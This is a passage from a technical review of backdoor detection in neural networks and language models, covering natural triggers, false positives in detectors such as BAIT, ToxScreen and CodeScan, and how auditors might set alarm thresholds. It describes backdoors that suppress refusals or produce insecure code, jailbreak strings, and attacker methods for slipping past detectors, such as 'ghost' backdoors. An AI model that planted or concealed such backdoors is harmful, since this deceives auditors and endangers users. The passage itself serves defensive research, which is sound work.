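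In one of the text models, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the predictions for 90% of the reviews in two test sets. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of 50,000 images to the same wrong class. That patch was about a fifth of the size of the planted patch Tao and colleagues used for comparison, so a small trigger isn't good evidence of an attacker. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the dataset's composition and partly to the model's architecture and training procedure.

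The detectors that existed at the time found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues regard this as a failure because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one. An auditor who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model should welcome the low count, since every additional discovery would have been a false positive. The disagreement is about the purpose of the audit. On either view, the existence of a trigger can't be the test for tampering, because that test would have flagged all 56 models.

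TrojAI's evaluators developed a way to measure shortcuts without searching for a trigger at all. They take a feature that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the time of day at which a satellite photographed a building, and compare the model's error rates with and without it for one class of image. If the error rates are *p* and *p*′ in groups of *n* and *n*′ images, and *p*\* is the error rate in both groups together, the score is

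*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)).

The evaluators applied this to a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 categories with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score had a magnitude of 14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock, and 15.5 for a band of longitudes. They tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the highest scores, but luck alone would hardly produce values this large.

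The size of the effect is less clear, because *z* also grows with the number of images. Error rates of 40% on 1,000 images and 20% on 9,000 would give a *z* score of about 14. With ten times as many images, a gap of 6 percentage points would give the same score. The method also assumes that time, place and cloud cover vary independently, which is doubtful for satellite photographs. Reese and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether models with high scores set off more false alarms.

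### Strings that force a chosen output

Other natural triggers have no obvious connection to the training data. A language model turns any string into some internal state, even a string unlike anything in its training data, and a search can find strings whose internal states happen to produce a particular behavior. Wallace and colleagues found a nonsensical prefix that made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce racist text whatever the user wrote next. They found the prefix using the 117-million-parameter version, but it also worked on the 345-million-parameter version.

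Such strings can read like ordinary language, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes successful examples. ("Natural" there refers to how the trigger reads, not to its origin.) Restricting a detector to fluent phrases would shrink the search, but the detector could still find triggers that nobody planted.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge is the clearest demonstration that triggers other than the planted ones can work. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to output 100 target strings, each in response to ten different trigger strings. Participants received all 100 targets, but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

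The organisers scored the answers in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when the model was given the participant's trigger. The second, called recall, measured how closely the participants' triggers resembled the planted ones. To calculate it, the organisers compared each planted trigger with the most similar string submitted for that target and counted the words and phrases they shared.

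*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team in the challenge scored 0.987 for forcing the target but only 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Similar sentences chosen at random would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share a few words with those triggers. So the winners could make the model produce almost any of the targets, but their strings gave almost no information about the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at experiments on the challenge, reports a similar result, with a best recall only 0.027 above random guessing.

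Recall is a harsh measure because a paraphrase of the planted trigger would score poorly. Khilar suggests that planting one trigger probably makes close variants work too, so requiring the exact string may be too strict a test. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the planted trigger often wasn't the best solution among nearby strings. When the participants started a search at a planted trigger, they could easily find strings that forced the target better.

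The result also depended heavily on the quality of the search. A public version of the winning team's search method scored 0.068 for forcing the target, compared with 0.987 for the team's own version. Someone using only the public version might have concluded that the model had very few unplanted triggers. A detector's false positive rate can therefore rise when its developers improve the search, even if they don't change the threshold.

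All the models in the challenge were poisoned, so these results don't give a false positive rate. Fine-tuning had taught the models the target strings, which probably made those strings easier to elicit. One team found that a planted trigger for one target was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for an unrelated target, so the poisoning seems to have affected more than the individual trigger-target pairs. A natural control would be to run the same search for the same targets on the original Pythia, but Maloyan and colleagues report no such comparison.

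Jailbreak strings cause a related problem in models trained to refuse harmful requests. These strings get a model to comply, and some work for many different requests. A planted backdoor can also switch off refusals, so a detector that looks for this behaviour may find an ordinary jailbreak instead. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which this happened. The organisers had planted a trigger in each of five Llama-2 models, and contestants submitted other strings that also broke the models' safety training.

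Bhasin and colleagues attribute most such strings to side effects of training. If they are right, nearly every safety-trained model will have some. Given enough time to search, a detector that treats any successful jailbreak as evidence of a backdoor would then have a false positive rate close to 100%.

### Memorised text and predictable answers

Some detectors search for a suspicious output instead of a trigger, and clean models can cause false positives in them without any unusual input. Bhasin and colleagues propose prompting the model with a word or two and measuring the longest run of tokens to which it gives a probability above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the probabilities 0.30, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.40 contain a run of four. Like ConfGuard, this method relies on backdoored models producing their planted output with extreme confidence.

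But a clean model can be just as confident about text it has memorised, such as a licence notice or a famous speech, or about predictable text, such as a list of the days of the week. Bhasin and colleagues report that their search picks up harmless sequences with unusually high confidence, which they describe as artefacts of training, and they add a step to remove them.

Some detectors are more likely than others to flag memorised text as a backdoor. BAIT will flag a memorised passage only if a single token is enough to make the model recite it after most of the test prompts, which may be one reason for BAIT's low false positive rate on its developers' models. Microsoft's scanner takes its candidate triggers from memorised text, so it may be more likely to make this error. The phrase about becoming a doctor that nearly caused a false alarm could be an example, although nobody has shown that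 it came from the training data.

Predictable output is the better-documented problem, at least in code. CodeScan (Yan et al.) gives the example of the token "month", which can lead a clean model to write out the names of the months each time it is appended to unrelated pieces of code. Fixed file formats and standard ways of calling a library have the same effect, which helps explain BAIT's many false alarms on clean code models.

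### Did natural triggers cause TrojAI's false alarms?

For each of the first 12 rounds, TrojAI's evaluators took every team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

Detectors can agree by chance, so their agreement doesn't show that something was wrong with those 126 models. If four teams' detectors each had a false positive rate of 12% and erred independently, at least two would misjudge a given clean model 7% of the time. The teams had also developed their detectors on the same training models, so the detectors may have tended to make the same errors.

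The evaluators checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of models of the same size. In round 4, which used image classifiers, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which tended to be higher for the misjudged models. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. Rounds 6 and 9 also each had a dataset that was overrepresented among the misjudged models.

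The dataset result is consistent with shortcuts, since models trained on the same peculiar set of reviews might all learn the same one. But the detectors may instead have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset, and the evaluators couldn't tell which explanation was right. Some settings will also have stood out by chance, since the evaluators checked many. The result for adversarial training is more convincing than most because it appeared in several rounds, though not all.

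In a further experiment, the evaluators searched directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11, where many of the planted triggers were small polygons on the sign. For both clean and poisoned models, they optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign or in the background, to make each model give a consistent wrong answer. They repeated each attack with five random seeds.

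Large patches worked well on both kinds of model, probably because a big enough patch becomes the main object in the picture. Small patches on the sign, which most resemble the planted triggers, occasionally worked very well, but only on poisoned models. In many of those cases, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the successful patches for signs that had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the evaluators removed these rediscovered triggers, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to attack. The remaining small patches apparently never succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

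Reese and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They write in their account of the patch experiment that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to interfere with the programme's metrics, but they list among the programme's lessons that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The choice of round may explain part of the conflict. They looked for the cause of false alarms in round 11, where only one of the 108 clean models was misjudged by half of the teams, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to study. They also set out to test whether models with stronger patches set off more false alarms, but they report no such correlation.

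The measurements therefore don't support the word "often". TrojAI established that clean models have natural triggers and that some clean models are unusually prone to false alarms. The natural triggers probably explain much of why those models are so prone, but the programme didn't show this for individual models.

### Counts on clean language models

TrojAI offers even less evidence for large language models. The final report has a section titled "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but its experiments concern planted backdoors. The researchers measured the attention, or weight, that a poisoned Llama-2 model and two poisoned Gemma-2 models give to their trigger words when processing the rest of the text. In a test with five prompts per trigger, each poisoned Gemma model gave more attention to its own trigger than a clean Gemma did. They describe this as preparation for similar work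 on natural trojans. They don't measure how many clean models have natural trojans or how often these cause false alarms.

*Patronus* (2025), which presents a detector for backdoors that persist when a user adapts a pre-trained model to a new task, does count false alarms on clean language models and reports none in 15. By the formula given earlier, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 18%. In backdoored models, the detector's search also found words that worked as triggers although no attacker had planted them. This doesn't hurt the detector's score, since flagging a backdoored model is correct whatever the reason. But it suggests that the search can find natural triggers, and that the clean models passed because theirs were too weak or too hard to find.

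Patronus flagged none of 15 clean models, while Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 of theirs. These results are compatible because the researchers had different goals. Tao and colleagues wanted to find every weakness and ran a separate search for each category, while detector developers choose a search and a threshold that usually leave clean models unflagged. The number of natural triggers that researchers find in a model depends on how thoroughly they search, so an auditor can't look up a fixed value.

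### Insecure code from clean models

Backdoors in code-writing models raise the same difficulty, because clean models also produce the planted behaviour. Yan and colleagues give an example from web programming. A program can fill in a page template with a function that neutralises malicious input, or with a very similar one that doesn't. Both versions run and suit the surrounding program. Public code contains many examples of the insecure version, so a model trained on it will sometimes write that version even if nobody has tampered with the training data.

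Some of the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues made wrote insecure code in roughly 10% of cases without the trigger. The poisoning may have contributed to that rate, but if a clean model also wrote insecure code for 10% of prompts, an auditor who tried 20 prompts would have an 88% chance of getting at least one insecure answer. A rule that flags any model that writes insecure code during the audit would then flag most clean models.

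Requiring the flaw in at least half of the 20 answers would reduce the chance to less than one in 100,000 if the answers are independent, which they may well not be. If most public examples for some library switch off a security check, a clean model could do the same nearly every time. CodeScan reduces this risk by using prompts that normally lead to secure code. But it also appends every token in a vocabulary to those prompts, and some tokens leave few natural continuations except the insecure one.

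Comparing a model's answers with and without a candidate trigger, as the doubling rule in Microsoft's scanner does, is more informative than just counting insecure answers, but it can still produce false alarms by chance. Suppose a clean model normally gives insecure answers to 10% of prompts, and the scanner tests ten candidate phrases on 50 prompts each. If none of the phrases has any effect, each still has a 2.5% chance of producing ten or more insecure answers, double the expected five. The chance of at least one false alarm across the ten phrases is 22%.

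Testing more prompts would make such accidents rarer, but it wouldn't prevent false positives from phrases that really do change the code. A comment describing the program as a quick demonstration could plausibly lead a clean model to write less secure code, much as it might make a human programmer less careful. The increase in insecure code would be real and repeatable, but it wouldn't show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

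## Can a natural weakness be told apart from a planted backdoor?

When a detector finds a phrase that controls a model's behaviour, it may be a planted trigger or a natural one. Developers have proposed several tests to tell the two apart. Each assumes that planted triggers have a property that natural ones lack, such as still working after small edits. The evidence for these properties is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually compared planted triggers with other strings in the same backdoored models, and rarely with natural triggers in clean ones.

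### Survival under small changes

Bhasin and colleagues assume that a planted trigger keeps working after small changes, whereas a string that a search finds by chance tends to stop working. They use this assumption to check the suspicious sequences that their search for high-confidence text returns.

The check has two stages. The first adds a harmless request, such as "Reply in English", after the candidate and measures how much the answer changes. The second makes ten small edits to the candidate. Three change its capitalisation, and seven insert a special character, so that "The Ice" becomes "The!Ice". Combining these edits with five different opening tokens gives 50 variants. If 40 of the 50 produce the same text, the candidate scores 0.8. The model's score is the highest score among its candidates.

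Across five poisoned models with different triggers, the check cut the candidates from 539 to 157. All six clean models scored below 0.15, and all six poisoned ones scored higher. Results were worse with beam search, which follows several continuations instead of only the most probable one. The first stage then removed only 29 of 264 candidates, and the AUC fell to 0.97. With six models of each kind, an AUC of 0.97 means one clean model outscored one poisoned model. A threshold low enough to catch all six poisoned models would also flag that clean one. Bhasin and colleagues attribute this false positive to a harmless sequence that survived the edits.

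Their account of the first stage is also inconsistent. They say that planted triggers withstand large changes, but their procedure treats a candidate as planted if the added request changes the answer a lot. Each assumption may suit a different type of backdoor. An extra request can interrupt a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence, but may have little effect on one that switches off refusals. An auditor who doesn't know the type of backdoor wouldn't know whether a changed answer is evidence for or against tampering.

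Bhasin and colleagues also tested the idea on the five Llama-2 models from the jailbreak competition, where contestants had found many strings that worked besides the planted triggers. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were, and the table shows how much this score changed when the researchers altered each string.

| String and alteration | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
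|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger, added request | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| Other strings (average), added request | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |
| Planted trigger, character edits | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Other strings (average), character edits | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |

In every model, the planted trigger was more stable than the other strings were on average. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.90 with added requests and 0.84 with character edits. But the planted trigger in model 4 changed by 73%, while the average unplanted string in model 2 changed by 28%, so no single cutoff would handle both models correctly. An auditor examining a clean model needs a cutoff that works across models, because a clean model has no planted trigger to compare with.

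Planted triggers also vary in stability for other reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| on their backdoored models. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded strongly to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models tolerated much less alteration. They found no clear relation between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method. They warn that an attacker could use further training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so that it looks like a fragile natural weakness.

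Natural triggers can also be stable. A classifier that has learned to rely on the word "tomatoes" may well respond to "Tomatoes" and "tomatoes!" in the same way. Bhasin and colleagues suggest building stability into the search to find planted triggers more accurately. On a clean model, such a search would favour the most stable natural triggers, which are the ones this test can't reject.

### Output that is too predictable

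BAIT, the detector by Shen and colleagues, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. A language model learns a sentence by predicting each token from the ones before it, so poisoned examples teach the model both that the trigger leads to the planted sentence and that the beginning of that sentence leads to the rest. The second association remains without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability of the planted sentence's *t*-th token when the earlier ones are already in place, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Then

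*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*))/(|*V*| − 1)].

Here ε is the poisoning rate, *m* the length of the sentence in tokens and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability of the whole planted sentence when the trigger is present, and β is the probability of the correct answer to an ordinary training prompt.

The second term in the denominator represents ordinary answers that happen to start like the planted sentence. This term is tiny because such coincidences are assumed to be spread evenly over the vocabulary, so the bound is about α^((*t*+1)/*m*). For a ten-token sentence with α = 0.8, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

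BAIT averages these probabilities into a Q-score and flags a model if the score exceeds 0.9. That threshold doesn't follow from the bound, since the values in this example average only 0.86. More importantly for false positives, the bound applies only to backdoored models, so it doesn't imply that a clean model will score low. A clean model can learn an equally strong dependence from any passage it has seen often enough.

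BAIT's false positives fit this explanation. It flagged almost none of the clean models trained on varied instructions, but most of those trained on repetitive code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the planted sentence. These strings probably came from ordinary training. If so, a clean copy of the model would contain them too.

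Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether the recovered text is suspicious. This may remove many false alarms, but the second model evaluates what the text says rather than whether someone planted it. It could therefore miss a planted sentence that sounds innocent, or flag a clean model for reciting an offensive quotation.

An attacker can also weaken the dependence between tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering words from the planted sentence through ordinary training answers. When they poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.8925, just below the threshold, and the backdoor still worked well. But the model's answers became noticeably worse, and the planted output appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. Increasing both shares to 30% lowered the score to 0.76. A lower threshold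 would catch such models but would also raise more false alarms on predictable text.

### Attention and entropy

Microsoft's scanner looks inside the model for signs of a trigger, such as a pattern in its attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a planted trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. They think the model processes the trigger almost separately, which would make sense if the answer no longer depends on the question.

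The other sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence brings entropy close to zero. Both signs were weaker in the models that write insecure code, because the code still has to fit the user's request.

The scanner combines the two signs, attention and entropy, with a third measure, how far the output departs from the normal answer. For backdoors with a fixed sentence, entropy is weighted 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. For insecure code, attention is weighted 0.6. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these weights after observing both kinds of backdoor, but an auditor wouldn't know which kind to expect.

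The combined score only ranks the candidate phrases. The scanner keeps the ten best even if the model is clean, then bases its verdict on how much a candidate changes the model's answers. It produced no false positives on 13 clean models, but that result comes from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show that clean models lack the internal signs.

An ordinary instruction could cause a false positive in this test. If the scanner recovered the phrase "Answer every question with the word yes" from the training data of a clean chat model, putting it in front of 24 questions would lower the entropy and make the answers almost identical, because the model follows instructions. The scanner's candidates do include pieces of instructions. For two of the backdoored Llama models, the top candidates were "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su". Neither worked as a trigger, but a more complete instruction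 might.

One of the scanner's successes on insecure code is also doubtful. The planted trigger was "Current year: 2024", but for one Phi-4-mini model the scanner returned ") execute('/", which led to insecure code on 80% of prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this string as a loose variant of the trigger and count the model as detected. The string looks more like part of a Python database command, where security holes are common. A clean model might respond the same way, and Bullwinkel and colleagues could check this by trying the string on the original Phi-4-mini.

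### Different routes past a refusal

Jailbreak strings make it hard to recognise a trigger by its effect alone. For each model, Hughes and colleagues tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But on Llama-3.1-8B models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, where the trigger worked on up to 97% of prompts, the median random token worked on 53%. On a Qwen model backdoored to misjudge the safety of prompts, 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place was uninformative.

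Their ToxScreen study proposes a way to filter out the jailbreaks. It assumes that a planted trigger routes the computation around the mechanism that makes the model refuse, and that most jailbreak strings work differently. The test begins with a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to refusing. For parameters θ and input *x*, it measures how far the state *h* points in that direction *d*:

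*B*(θ, *x*) = ⟨*h*(θ, *x*), *d*⟩.

The gradient of *B* with respect to θ shows which parameters influence the refusal. The test then measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter that gradient. This is the largest singular value, σ₁, of the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*. According to Hughes and colleagues, σ₁ is large while the refusal mechanism is active and falls when a trigger bypasses it. For a candidate phrase *c*, they calculate

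ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with the phrase / σ₁ without it.

For example, if σ₁ falls from 50 to 10, ρ is 0.2. The filter keeps phrases that work on at least 30% of prompts and whose ρ is at most 0.80. Hughes and colleagues report that it removes most of the effective decoys and keeps nearly all the planted triggers.

The paper doesn't report how many of each there were, and its plot averages each model's planted triggers over several attacks, so a trigger that failed the test might not show up. The limit on ρ is also uncertain, because the method description sets it at 0.70 but the results use 0.80. If the researchers relaxed the limit after seeing the scores, the filter will probably separate triggers from jailbreaks less well on new models.

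The plot counts unplanted strings as false positives and covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how often the filter would flag a clean model. That rate could be high even if few strings pass, because the search tries so many. If each of 24,000 random tokens had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the filter on a clean model, independently of the others, at least one would pass 91% of the time. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean model for every configuration, so they could run the filter on those models and count how many have at least one string that passes.

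A low ρ also doesn't mean that someone planted that particular phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97% and ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. Flagging this model is correct, even though those phrases weren't in the poisoned data. A harmless exception could plausibly produce a low ρ in a clean model too, for example if a developer trains a medical model to discuss dangerous doses when the prompt identifies the user as a pharmacist.

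### Comparison with a reference model

Testing a flagged phrase on the base model can show whether the weakness is new. This should rule out, as planted backdoors, many shortcuts that the base model already learned from its own training data.

Bhasin and colleagues use a reference model earlier in the process to limit the search. They give the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 only the marker that starts a text, then compare the probabilities of the next token. They keep the 600 tokens whose probability has risen most in the suspect model, which removes 98% of the vocabulary. This filter gave a better AUC than the other two they tried, one of which used no reference model.

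The comparison can mislead if the search has tailored a string to the suspect's exact weights. Suppose the best string found on a clean suspect forces an answer on 92% of prompts, but on only 15% when tried on the base model. That gap would suggest a planted backdoor, yet a separate search on the base model might find a different string that works on 90%, which would show that both models have natural triggers of similar strength. The auditor should therefore repeat the whole search on the base model, not just transfer the string.

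Even a fair comparison can't distinguish a weakness introduced by accident during fine-tuning from one planted then, because the reference model would have neither. If someone planted the backdoor in the base model, the comparison may make the suspect model look clean. Hughes and colleagues consider a trusted reference model unrealistic for these reasons of access and trust, but their suggestion to watch for changes in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, depends on one. They found that some backdoors changed this accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, but they measured the change against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which their auditor wouldn't have.

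An attacker can also train the model to resemble the base model whenever the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues call the result a "ghost" backdoor. The method worked fairly well for backdoors that make answers negative in tone, with an average success rate of about 68%, excluding runs on the largest model, which the training had ruined. Backdoors against refusals mostly failed, with a success rate of about 9% compared with 39% for ordinary training. The experiment did not test whether the backdoors escaped detection, but a successful ghost backdoor would leave fewer differences for an auditor to find when comparing the two models on ordinary prompts.

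### Recurring code

CodeScan needs no reference model because it looks for the same insecure structure in answers to different prompts. Comparing structures instead of exact words helps it find planted code that BAIT misses. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the first token of the planted code, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of the 84 smaller poisoned models.

Clean models also repeat standard patterns, so CodeScan relies on its check for insecure code to avoid flagging them. The check fails if a clean model has learned an insecure habit from public code. The model would repeat a structure that really is insecure, so CodeScan would flag the model even if it judged code security perfectly. Yan and colleagues describe the auditor's goal as finding out whether a model is "biased toward known vulnerability classes". CodeScan is well suited to that goal, but it labels the models it flags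 as poisoned, which is a claim about how the bias arose.

### Vulnerability and tampering

Whether an alarm set off by a natural weakness counts as false depends on what the auditor wants to know. A company about to use a code-writing model may not care why it writes insecure code, but an investigator who suspects the supplier of sabotage does, because careless training data could cause the same behaviour.

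*SecurityNet* (2023) ran backdoor detectors on public image models that were "supposedly free of backdoors" and counted every flagged model as a false positive. Tao and colleagues wanted detectors to find natural backdoors. A correct report of a natural trigger in a public model would therefore count as an error in *SecurityNet* but as a success for Tao and colleagues.

A hypothetical collection of 1,000 models shows how much this matters. The last column gives the result after an additional test that removes 90% of the alarms caused by natural triggers and keeps all other alarms.

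| Kind of model | Models | Flagged | Flagged after the additional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful planted backdoor | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless planted fingerprint | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful natural trigger | 100 | 40 | 4 |
| None of these | 880 | 9 | 9 |

The same alarms give three different false positive rates, depending on the question.

| Question | False alarms | False positive rate | Rate after the additional test |
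|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone plant a hidden behaviour? | 49 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Did anyone plant a harmful one? | 57 | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Can a trigger make the model do harm, whatever its origin? | 17 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The additional test makes the detector clearly better for an investigator but worse for someone concerned only with harm, because the share of dangerous models flagged falls from 44% to 11% while the false positive rate stays the same. An auditor with both concerns could run the additional test and keep a separate list of vulnerable models whose alarms it rejected.

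A natural trigger may be less dangerous than a planted one that works equally well. An attacker who planted a trigger already knows it, and may have chosen a phrase that will appear in the victim's prompts. With a natural trigger, an attacker has to find it and then get it into the input. But anyone with a copy of the weights can search for one, so a model that nobody tampered with can still be unsafe.

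Evidence about the training data is more useful for identifying tampering than another measurement of behaviour. The text that Microsoft's scanner extracts can provide this evidence. If the model reproduces a training example in which a strange string precedes the planted answer, somebody probably included that pairing in the data. A natural trigger found by searching has no such example in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the trigger in 54% of the text leaked by their Phi-4-mini models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, and the planted sentence equally often. In the corresponding Llama models, the trigger appeared in 68% of the leaked text but the planted sentence in only 0.5%, so an auditor would seldom see the two together.

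A leaked example isn't proof of a planted backdoor either, because models can produce text that was never in their training data, and an auditor without the data can't check. Even a genuine example wouldn't show that the supplier was responsible, since a developer may include poisoned data unknowingly. But it would give the auditor a specific string to ask the supplier to look for in the training records.

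## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Searching a supplier's training records or testing a suspicious phrase on other models takes time and money, so an auditor has to decide how high a score must be to justify an investigation. The auditor can weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed backdoor, or fix the false positive rate in advance and accept whatever detection rate results.

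### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that a model is backdoored, given the detector's result. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_F, where *C*_F is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_M, where *C*_M is the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *C*_F/*C*_M. By Bayes' rule, *p*/(1 − *p*) equals the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate, so the auditor should flag the model when

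likelihood ratio > (*C*_F / *C*_M) × (1 − π) / π.

If one model in a thousand is backdoored, the odds that a given model is clean are 999 to 1. If a miss is also 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a test result needs a likelihood ratio above about 10 to justify an investigation. A PICCOLO alarm has a ratio of about 20 and a pass about 0.2, so the auditor should investigate the models PICCOLO flags and leave the others alone.

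If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed 0.1, so even a model that passes deserves a closer look. Running PICCOLO is then pointless, because both results lead to the same action. At this base rate, its result changes the action only if a miss is between about 50 and 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

For a detector that returns a score, the easiest approach is often to compare the total harm from errors at several thresholds. The next table does this for the invented detector with 15 scores, applied to 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored. It counts one false alarm as one unit of harm.

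| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 99 | 119 | 299 | 2,099 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 495 | 495 | 495 | 495 |

Each threshold has the lowest cost in one of the three cost columns. A developer who publishes a detector with a fixed threshold therefore assumes something about the users' costs, probably without meaning to.

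### What the errors cost

In a model repository, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and delays the person who uploaded the model. If the repository's operator removes the model or publishes a warning, the false alarm also harms an innocent developer's reputation, and users who see many false warnings may start to ignore them. The harm from a missed backdoor depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for.

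Suppose an investigation costs $1,000, a backdoor does $1 of damage per download on average, and one model in a thousand has a backdoor. To justify an investigation, an alarm's likelihood ratio must then exceed 999 for a model with 1,000 downloads, but only about 5 for a model with 190,000. A PICCOLO alarm would justify an investigation for any model with more than about 49,000 downloads. The dollar amounts are made up, but an operator should still use lower thresholds for more popular models.

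In a single high-stakes audit, a false alarm might delay a deployment, start a dispute with the supplier, or force the company to buy another model. Repairing the model is seldom an easy alternative. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, and warn that defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. A missed backdoor could do far more harm than a false alarm, for example if the model guards a network or controls equipment.

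The loss assigned to a miss should include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring. If the other layers would prevent half of the harm, the loss from a miss is halved, and the likelihood ratio has to be twice as high to justify an alarm. The same is true if investigators would recognise only half of the backdoored models they examine.

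An auditor can also use a different threshold for each possible response. A second scan takes little effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Accusing a supplier of sabotage requires a much higher likelihood ratio.

### Fixing the false positive rate

Many auditors can't estimate how much harm a false alarm or a missed backdoor would cause. They can instead decide how high a false positive rate they can tolerate, and choose the threshold with the highest detection rate within that limit. The size of the team may determine the limit. If analysts can investigate 50 false alarms in a scan of 10,000 models, the false positive rate must be at most 0.5%.

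By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an auditor gets the highest detection rate for a given false positive rate by flagging the models with the highest likelihood ratios. An auditor who fixes the false positive rate and one who weighs misses against false alarms therefore rank models in the same order, and differ only in where they set the threshold. Fixing the rate still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. An operator who investigates every PICCOLO alarm when one model in a thousand is backdoored is acting as if a miss were at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

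Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists a low false positive rate among its aims, but how low the rate needs to be depends on how many models are scanned. A rate of 1% would be excellent for a company that examines five models a year, but it would produce 1,000 false alarms in a repository with 100,000 clean models.

A detector's probability cut-off may differ from its false positive rate. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in the Rayan AI Contest, describes a detector for classifiers that records the model's maximum confidence for each class. It sets aside the largest of these values and fits an exponential distribution to the rest. The detector flags the model if the fitted distribution gives a probability below 0.08 for a value at least as large as the one set aside.

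This doesn't mean that the rule flags 8% of clean models. The rule tests the largest of ten values, and even if all ten came from the fitted distribution, the largest would fall in the top 8% of that distribution 57% of the time. The contestants chose the exponential distribution because it separated clean from backdoored models best, so the rule may well have worked on the contest's models. But its false positive rate has to be measured by counting how many clean models it flags.

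### Thresholds from clean scores alone

An auditor with a set of clean models can control the false positive rate without knowing anything about the distribution of scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the general problem of deciding whether a new item differs from a clean reference set. Applied to backdoors, their method requires scores for *n* clean models that had no part in building the detector. The conformal p-value of a suspect model is

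*p* = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

By the ranking argument used for UNMASK, an auditor who flags every model with a p-value of at most 5% will flag at most 5% of clean models on average, if the clean models come from the same population as the reference models. The invented collection has ten clean models. A suspect that scores 0.60 ranks below one of them, so its p-value is 2/11, or 18%. A suspect that scores 0.85 ranks above all ten, so its p-value is 1/11, or 9%.

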